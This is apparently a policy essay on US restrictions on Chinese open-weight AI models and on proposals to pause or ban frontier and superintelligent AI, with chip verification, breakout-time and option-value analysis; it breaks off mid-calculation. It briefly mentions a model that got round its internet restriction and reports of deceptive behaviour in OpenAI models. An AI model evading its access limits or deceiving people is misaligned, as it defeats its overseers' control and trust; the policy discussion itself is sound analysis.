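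### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

Most of the leading open models now come from China, so the US debate about restricting them is largely about Chinese companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

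Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July strengthened supporters of restrictions on Chinese AI models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* listed sanctions, security warnings and new liability for US companies that host the models among the options under discussion. The White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

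Industry objected quickly. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would raise costs for American start-ups while their foreign competitors kept full access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies defended open models in a second letter. Many signatories have a commercial interest in cheap models, but their opponents also stand to gain commercially, since a ban would protect the prices of closed American models.

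The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the problem of what a ban would cover. An American company might run a Chinese model on its own servers, a US start-up might improve one, or a European host might offer a version of it. A ban would have to define when such a model no longer counts as Chinese. It would also do little against criminals, who could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

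The risks that worry officials also need different remedies. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. This is a good answer to the fear that data will go to China, which was the Garante's concern about DeepSeek's own service. It doesn't address hidden flaws in the weights, which would be present on any server, or misuse by the person running the model, which is just as possible with an American open model.

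A seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published on 20 November, found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees recommended banning the models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek under a Department of Homeland Security order.

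The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is fairer for a company like the maker of Cursor, which built its main product on a Chinese model, than for a business that sends routine questions to one and could often switch models by changing its software. But a ban on models would depend much more on companies' honesty, because inspectors can find a radio mast more easily than a file.

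In November the administration was still avoiding a ban, but it was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to discourage that use through publicity. Congress had been working since September on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

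A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November may do more to limit which models become available, because it applies before a model exists. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that some operators already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

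Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. If a Kimi release narrowly fails to match a closed model's capability, the longer gap could add six months or more to the wait for an open equivalent from Moonshot, though another developer might publish one sooner. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the lag may shorten again, and withdrawing a closed model would then keep its capabilities unavailable for less time.

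## Proposals to halt all frontier development

Withdrawing one closed model keeps its abilities from the public only until another developer matches them, often within months. A halt that bound every developer would avoid this problem, and campaigners, researchers and politicians have proposed several since 2023. The proposals differ most in how the halt would end. The signatories of a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month halt. Later proposals would halt development until someone had shown that it was safe to resume. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. None of these halts has taken effect.

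### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if that failed, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

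The threshold was hard to apply. OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a rival couldn't easily tell whether its next model would be more powerful. The six months were a minimum. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but they set no test that a laboratory had to pass before resuming.

No leading developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk later founded xAI, which trains frontier models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that he has indicated he takes part in the race because it would go on without him. In December 2025 he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. If he is sincere, his case shows why a voluntary pause is hard to start, since a developer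 that expects the others to continue gains little by stopping alone.

### Coordinated pausing

On 30 September 2023, about when the six months would have run out, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a scheme that replaces the date with a test. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers halt only when a frontier model turns out to have a sufficiently dangerous ability, such as designing a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

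1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
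5. Developers resume once they meet certain safety thresholds.

The third step turns one company's pause into an industry-wide halt, and how many developers it stops depends on which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity but don't choose among them. The leading language models are alike in many of these respects, so a loose definition would stop nearly every developer, while a strict one might stop only the developer whose model failed.

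They also leave open how badly a model has to do to fail. They want pauses to be rare because a pause is so intrusive, but a threshold set too high would let a dangerous model pass.

The paper discusses four versions, which differ in what makes developers stop:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model it tests fails.
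- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

The scheme relies on goodwill unless developers or legislators add enforcement. Employees could report a company that skipped its tests, or developers could let an auditor read documents and interview staff. Versions that rest on an agreement may also conflict with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Alaga and Schuett think it could help if a third party passed on news of a failed test, so that competitors didn't deal with one another directly. A legal duty should avoid the antitrust problem altogether, but it requires legislation.

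The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This result supports the second step better than the third, because the survey statement doesn't mention competitors.

Coordinated pausing remains a proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the summer of 2026, but each company chose for itself what to stop and when to restart.

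### The Statement on Superintelligence and a draft treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Researchers, public figures and members of the public began signing the Statement in October 2025, and tens of thousands had signed by the end of the year. It has no legal force. It also doesn't set a computing threshold, name an enforcer or explain how to measure consensus, so others would have to turn its demand into rules.

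Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to write those rules. MIRI is a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

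The treaty would regulate training runs by the number of computing operations they use. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring and the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller runs. The upper limit is low enough to rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

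The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without anyone's approval. Single inventions can also bring sudden gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without such restrictions the computing limits would gradually stop working.

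Supporters of a halt argue from the size of the possible harm. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10 per cent, but supporters reply that no other field would accept a risk anywhere near that high.

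The draft treaty leaves the exact conditions for lifting the halt to negotiation. The suggested conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Meeting them could take decades. The treaty is still only a proposal by researchers, who accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures between countries and adding restrictions in stages.

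### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

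The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on sale. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a covered model to fix a safety fault.

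The restart condition depends on politics more than on evidence about AI. Congress could prolong the pause by underfunding the department, and a president who disliked it could end it early by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, companies would submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation.

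The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A critic could argue that models already on sale meet that description. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The bill itself uses this narrower definition, according to The Standard. Both definitions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

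The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. OpenAI has already reported deceptive behaviour in its models, so the department could interpret this clause broadly enough to cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent.

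Both bills are in committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when a new Congress meets in January 2027. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) said the proposal was unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what Democrats will do about AI.

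President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

| Proposal | What stops | Threshold | Who enforces it | What ends it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, then governments | At least six months | Nobody acted on it |
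| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Work on dangerous and similar models | A failed test, not yet defined | Depends on the version | Safety thresholds, not yet defined | Proposal |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None in figures | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support | No legal force |
| MIRI treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | 10^24 operations | Coalition led by the US and China | Conditions open to negotiation | Researchers' draft |
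| Sanders and Casar's pause, 2026 | Training, changes and new releases | 10^25 operations | New federal department | Department staffed and rules issued | In committee |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, 2026 | Superintelligence and its precursors | Defined by ability | New federal department | Nothing | In committee |

### Calls to slow down, and two refusals

This table leaves out some well-known appeals from 2026 because a developer could do everything they ask without ever halting training. *Pacing the Frontier*, from July, asks for the ability to slow AI development down but commits nobody to using it. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and asks for a slower pace. It proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries.

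Several AI executives have said they would slow down or stop if others did too. Sanders's office quotes Amodei in February as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. These promises require little of the companies while the condition remains unmet, but a government seeking an agreement could hold the companies to them.

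Trump rejected such proposals outright at the United Nations on 22 September, saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had just told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. His reasons were that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, that the United States is well ahead of China, and that international control is a "globalist scheme".

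Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a milder refusal. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but not that every company will. Casar responds to such voluntary commitments by arguing that other industries don't get to set safety rules by their own tolerance for risk.

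Others who worry about superintelligence also hesitate over a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach a deal that each side could verify.

### Finding the chips

A government can look for the hardware used in a training run, even though it can't see the run itself from outside. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition verify a halt by first locating existing chips, then tracking new ones from the factory, and then checking what the chips are being used for.

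Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, tips from employees and inspections of suspicious sites. Some critics think this search is unnecessary because newer chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power. The authors answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, however much computing power is under inspection elsewhere.

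Owners would have to move their chips into monitored facilities if they held more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025. A simple calculation shows how that limit fits the treaty's thresholds. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half an H100's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and that the chips work together without losses:

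| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours |

Somebody with 16 chips could pass the treaty's lower threshold within a week but would need two years to reach the forbidden level. Somebody with 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, could reach it in 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find fairly small sites quickly. Sanders and Casar's threshold is ten times higher than the treaty's forbidden level, so inspectors would have four months to find the same 1,000-chip site.

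Inspectors at a known data centre would first determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would need continuing physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. Reinforcement learning makes the two activities harder to tell apart because it involves so much inference. An inspector who saw only a model answering questions might not know whether anyone was scoring the answers and using the scores to adjust its weights.

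Checking the research restrictions would rely more on interviewing researchers. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. A halt with these checks would reveal much more about companies' work than a promise to pause, and the authors list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

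### Breakout time

Even good inspectors need time to find a hidden project, and governments need more time to respond. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a violator needs to go from breaking the rules to having the weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb.

For AI, breakout time depends heavily on how capable the permitted models are. Suppose, using invented figures, that three improvements separate today's models from a dangerous one, and that a violator with a secret data centre needs 12 months for the first, 8 for the second and 4 for the third. The steps get shorter because each better model helps with the research for the next. If a halt freezes development at today's level, the violator needs 24 months to reach the dangerous model. If it permits the first two improvements, the violator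 needs only 4. Inspectors who take 6 months to discover the project would have 18 months left to stop it in the first case, but would be 2 months too late in the second.

A model can therefore be safe to use and still be too capable to permit under a halt. This is a strong reason to stop well short of the dangerous level. But nobody knows where that level is or how much current models speed up research, so negotiators couldn't calculate a breakout time as confidently as physicists can for uranium.

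Governments could also limit the number of chips that anyone may hold, which would slow every step a violator takes. They could order developers to delete the weights of their best models. A violator would then have to start from a weaker model, though never one weaker than the best open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The deleted weights would still be gone after a temporary halt ended.

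Scher and colleagues admit that letting existing data centres keep operating may be a weakness of their treaty, because a government that openly left the agreement could immediately use its chips for training again. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier arrangement so that people could keep using the AI they have.

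### Unused computing power and defectors

A common objection to short pauses is that progress in chips and training methods continues while large training runs are halted. Suppose that the number of chips doubles every year (an invented rate) and that methods improve threefold each year, as they have in the past. After a six-month pause, a developer could start a run with about 2.4 times the effective computing power it had before. After a two-year pause, it could use 36 times as much. The first model after the halt might then be a much larger jump than any before it, and safety researchers would have missed the intermediate models on which to test their methods.

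This is a good argument against a pause that stops only training. It doesn't show that such a pause makes things worse overall, because without it the developer would have had the same chips and methods by the same date and would already have used them. A halt could also slow the accumulation of chips and methods. The MIRI treaty restricts research for this purpose, and companies that expected a long halt would probably order fewer chips. A separate bill from Sanders, published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That would limit the space for new chips, though owners could still replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings.

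Developers may also shift their chips to other projects during a pause, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Alaga and Schuett repeat advice to plan for this, so that a sudden stop doesn't leave expensive machines idle. Shifting chips makes a pause cheaper and so easier to accept, but the pause may then slow the industry less.

Defection is the more serious problem. Developers that obey a pause lose time, and those that ignore it can take the others' customers and staff. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no others did, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. On those figures, the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have erased the American lead if only American companies had observed it.

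Trump's refusal is most persuasive on this point, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. But the argument supports a treaty at least as well as a race. It also assumes that the lead is useful for safety. A country six months ahead could pause for two or three months and still be first, if it knew how far behind the others were.

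### How long halts end

A long halt gives researchers more time but makes the conditions for ending it more important. A halt meant to be temporary might never end. A few determined sceptics might prevent the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement requires. Officials would have a reason to keep the halt in place, because they would be blamed for a disaster if they lifted it, while few people would blame them for medicines that were never invented. A country that had fallen behind in AI would also have a reason to prolong it. Under the treaty, researchers might struggle to show that alignment methods work on superintelligence without building something close to it.

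Some critics think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might not be able to solve the problem and might not be trustworthy enough to rely on. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case the problem is hard. This precaution is reasonable if a government can end the halt early, so somebody has to decide beforehand who will judge whether the evidence justifies ending it.

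The opposite worry is that the halt would collapse. The paper names covert state projects and countries outside the agreement as the main threats. A leader who suspected a rival of cheating might prefer to abandon the treaty and race. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal less than three years after it took effect, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. If an AI treaty collapsed after ten years, the monitored data centres would hold far more computing power than they do now, and whoever controlled them could start training the same day.

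### Policing a permanent ban

A permanent ban avoids some of the ambiguity of a temporary halt. During a temporary halt, a company has good reasons to keep its research team together, reserve chips and plan its next model, but these activities look much like preparations to cheat. Under a permanent ban, it would have few innocent reasons to do them. Inspectors also don't have to judge whether the conditions for resuming have been met, and investors have little reason to fund a product that no one can ever legally sell.

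However, inspectors can recognise a violation only if the ban has a clear boundary. A rule against training runs above 10^24 operations is equally clear whether it lasts a year or forever. A ban on superintelligence is less clear, because developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. The bill partly addresses this by banning precursors, but regulators would then have to decide how much deception or help with weapons design to allow. A permanent ban would discourage investment more than a temporary halt does, but it wouldn't make a vaguely defined violation easier to detect.

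The main drawback of a permanent ban with no condition for lifting it is that people would lose the benefits of superintelligence even if scientists later learned how to avoid the dangers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Casar says he still expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs, since the bill wouldn't pause every system, and the MIRI treaty similarly exempts specialised uses such as self-driving cars. These exemptions would keep many of AI's benefits, but not those that only a much more capable general system could provide.

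Any long halt would also give governments more power over computing and research. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company succeeded in controlling superintelligence, ten people or fewer might hold that power. This argument depends on superintelligence being possible and fairly near. Someone who doubts either would see the surveillance as a certain harm accepted for speculative protection.

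Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, so in practice "permanent" means that the law sets no criteria for ending it. If researchers announced in 2040 that they could build superintelligence safely, the treaty's council would have criteria for judging the claim. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the researchers would have to persuade a majority in each chamber and a president to change the law.

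## How temporary and permanent measures differ

No general halt has taken effect, so a comparison of temporary and permanent measures must use narrower stops that developers and governments have carried out. The table first lists stops that have ended or have a planned end.

| Who ordered it | What stopped | Length | Compliance | Recovery | What could not be restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Complete within seven hours | Fable 5 from the next day, Mythos 5 for some users | Customers' working time |
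| Italy's Garante, March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | 29 days | OpenAI blocked access from Italy | Same day OpenAI reported meeting the conditions | Customers' working time |
| Three Southeast Asian governments, January 2026 | Grok | Up to 22 days | Local networks blocked it, but VPNs got round the block | After promises from X | Privacy of people whose altered images had spread |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | RL training | Two weeks for models meant for release, until 28 August for the largest run | Complete, by OpenAI's account | In stages | Training time |
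| OpenAI, September 2026 | Work on its most capable models | 11 days | Complete, by OpenAI's account, after a late first halt | 1 October | Training time |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Under way, by Anthropic's account | Due in January | Time against rivals |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Brief, though meant to last | Complete | Paying customers only | Free users' access |
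| OpenAI, February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Permanent | Complete, later in some custom GPTs | None, though newer models imitate it | The original's style |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | General access to Claude Opus 3 | Permanent | Complete | Subscribers kept access | Little |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | Complete | GPT-6.2 Astra after 50 days | Nothing customers had |
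| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of the model that got round its internet restriction | Permanent | Complete, by OpenAI's account | None planned | The unfinished model, if OpenAI deletes it |
| Garante, January 2025 | DeepSeek's use of Italians' data | No end set | App gone, website still open | None | Data already sent to China |
| FTC, 2021 | Everalbum's face recognition models | Permanent | Sworn report of deletion | None | The models |
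| Microsoft, April 2024 | WizardLM-2 | Permanent | Other people kept copies | Unofficial copies | A source people could trust |
| Runway, August 2024 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Permanent | Other people kept copies | Unofficial copies | Runway's own download page |

### Compliance

Companies will plausibly comply more readily with a stop they expect to end, because a company that hopes to resume service can gain by satisfying the authority that ordered the stop, as OpenAI did in Italy. If the stop is permanent, the authority has nothing to offer in return and must rely on penalties.

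The cases fit this theory only loosely. In four of them, a government body ordered a company to act. The Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok through local networks, so those blocks don't show whether xAI would obey an order. OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed orders that turned out to be temporary. Everalbum obeyed a permanent one, and DeepSeek left its website open despite an order with no end date. If one of the four companies was going to disobey for reasons unrelated to the length of the stop, there was an even chance that it would be one of the two facing an open-ended order.

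The authorities could also punish some of these companies more easily than others, since Everalbum was American and DeepSeek had no offices in Italy. We don't know what each company expected. Anthropic may have hoped its order would end quickly, but the threat of criminal penalties was reason enough to comply either way.

No government has ordered a large developer to permanently give up a model that earns it a lot of money. Companies have accepted permanent stops when they chose to stop or had fairly little to lose. Those cases are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond to an order to delete its best-selling model, because the company would have far more reason to fight that order in court.

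Whether a measure worked depended more on who controlled the copies than on the length of the stop. Where a company held the only working copies and the authority could punish it, the model stopped, whether for 18 days or for good. The permanent measures that failed involved either a company the regulator could not reach in practice or weights that other people had already downloaded. Those people could have ignored a temporary stop just as easily.

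When companies stopped voluntarily, they could choose terms they were prepared to accept, so those stops are weak evidence of whether they would obey an order. But even a company that has decided to stop can fail to do so promptly. OpenAI's automatic halt didn't work on 20 September, and the same failure would have been a problem under a permanent order.

A long pause may become harder to maintain, even if the parties were willing at the start. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. One country starts six months behind. If it broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, assuming the leader stayed paused. After two years of pausing, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have more chips. The other country would therefore have less time to respond,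 and inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more.

In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures come from assumed national payoffs and an invented scenario, so they are not forecasts. They also concern governments rather than companies, whose pauses in the table lasted weeks. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that a five-year pause would be as easy to comply with as an 11-day one.

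### Recovery

Restarting a model took very little time once the developer had permission. The developers spent most of the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline, and most of the 29 days that ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, negotiating and making changes that the authorities wanted.

The services also came back changed. Fable 5 had a stricter filter, ChatGPT had new notices and forms, and Grok had lost some of its image editing. Making such changes was partly the purpose of stopping the services. A regulator that only wants a fault repaired would consider the changed service a successful recovery, but a customer whose harmless requests now fail might not.

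For customers, a permanent withdrawal can be less disruptive than a temporary one if it comes with enough warning. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a business has time to test a replacement and move its software, and may lose no working time. Fable 5's customers had no warning. But notice doesn't help researchers who need the original model to check an old result.

Longer pauses could have effects that lifting them doesn't reverse. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a polluted lake that loses its trout. When the pollution falls back to its earlier level, the trout may not return, because another species has taken their place. Scientists call this hysteresis. A rival can take a suspended model's place in much the same way.

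It is unclear whether this has happened to any of the suspended models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures for how many customers left during a suspension and came back. The longest completed suspension of a model in use lasted 29 days, in Italy in 2023, when OpenAI had few serious rivals. A developer might lose more customers in a suspension of the same length today.

### Reversibility

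The losses in the table's last column differ greatly in size. A developer that stops training for 11 days loses that time, while one that deletes every copy of a model loses the model, even if somebody later proves that it was safe. Neither kind of stop undoes earlier harm. Neither Grok's temporary suspension in Indonesia nor a permanent ban could make anyone forget the altered photographs.

A permanent withdrawal with stored weights, like that of Claude Opus 3, is closer to a pause than to deletion in this respect.

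When there is doubt, the greater loss from deletion seems to favour a pause, though a pause has drawbacks of its own and its advantage depends on somebody learning something while it lasts.

### Option value

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural areas when the future value of preserving them is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A government that waits can still build the road later, but once it builds, it can't get the old forest back if people turn out to value it more than expected.

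Henry proved that planners make irreversible decisions too often if they replace each uncertain quantity with its average before choosing. Even planners with no particular dislike of risk make this error, because an average leaves out the chance to act differently once they know the truth.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods, where A and B are the uncertain benefits of two choices in the second period. Someone who commits now can at best pick the choice with the higher average benefit, which yields max(E[A], E[B]), where E is the average, or expected value. Someone who waits until they learn the actual benefits can pick whichever choice turns out better, which yields E[max(A, B)] on average. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the difference between them is called the option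 value, or quasi-option value.

Waiting has this value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise warns that, in practical cost-benefit analysis, a delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

### A pause in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a new model with an 8% chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, running the model brings benefits worth 10 if it is safe and causes losses of 100 if it is unsafe. The developer can run the model, withdraw and delete it, or pause it for one period to study it. Assume for now that running the model commits everyone to both periods, as publishing the weights would.

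| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, learn the truth, run only if safe | 0 | 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then run | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Pausing is the best choice if it reveals the truth. It gives up an expected 1.2 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8 in the second. That 8 is the option value in Fisher's sense, the difference in value between a pause with learning and one without. Without learning, the pause only delays the same risk, and running the system is better, with an expected value of 2.4 compared with 1.2 for pausing.

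A pause can be worthwhile even if it might not produce an answer. If it reveals the truth with probability *a* and otherwise provides no information, it is worth 9.2*a* + 1.2(1 − *a*), or 1.2 + 8*a*. This exceeds 2.4 when *a* is above 0.15, so a study with a one in five chance of settling the question would justify the pause.

The developer also has to be able to bring a safe model back. Let *r* be the probability that it can. The pause is then worth 9.2*r*, which exceeds the 2.4 from running the model only if *r* is above about 0.26. *r* could be low because officials have no procedure for lifting an order or because the customers have gone. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, notes that a delay counts as an option only if it comes with a credible right to act later. Anthropic had no such right in June until Commerce reversed its position.

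Deletion never wins in these calculations because a paused model does no harm. Now suppose that someone might steal the paused model or restart it despite the danger, and raise the loss from an unsafe model to 200 a period. Running is now worth 2 × (0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 200) = −13.6. Let *q* be the probability that a paused but unsafe model gets loose and does one period's harm. Assuming again that a safe model can always return, the pause is worth:

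9.2 − 0.08 × *q* × 200 = 9.2 − 16*q*

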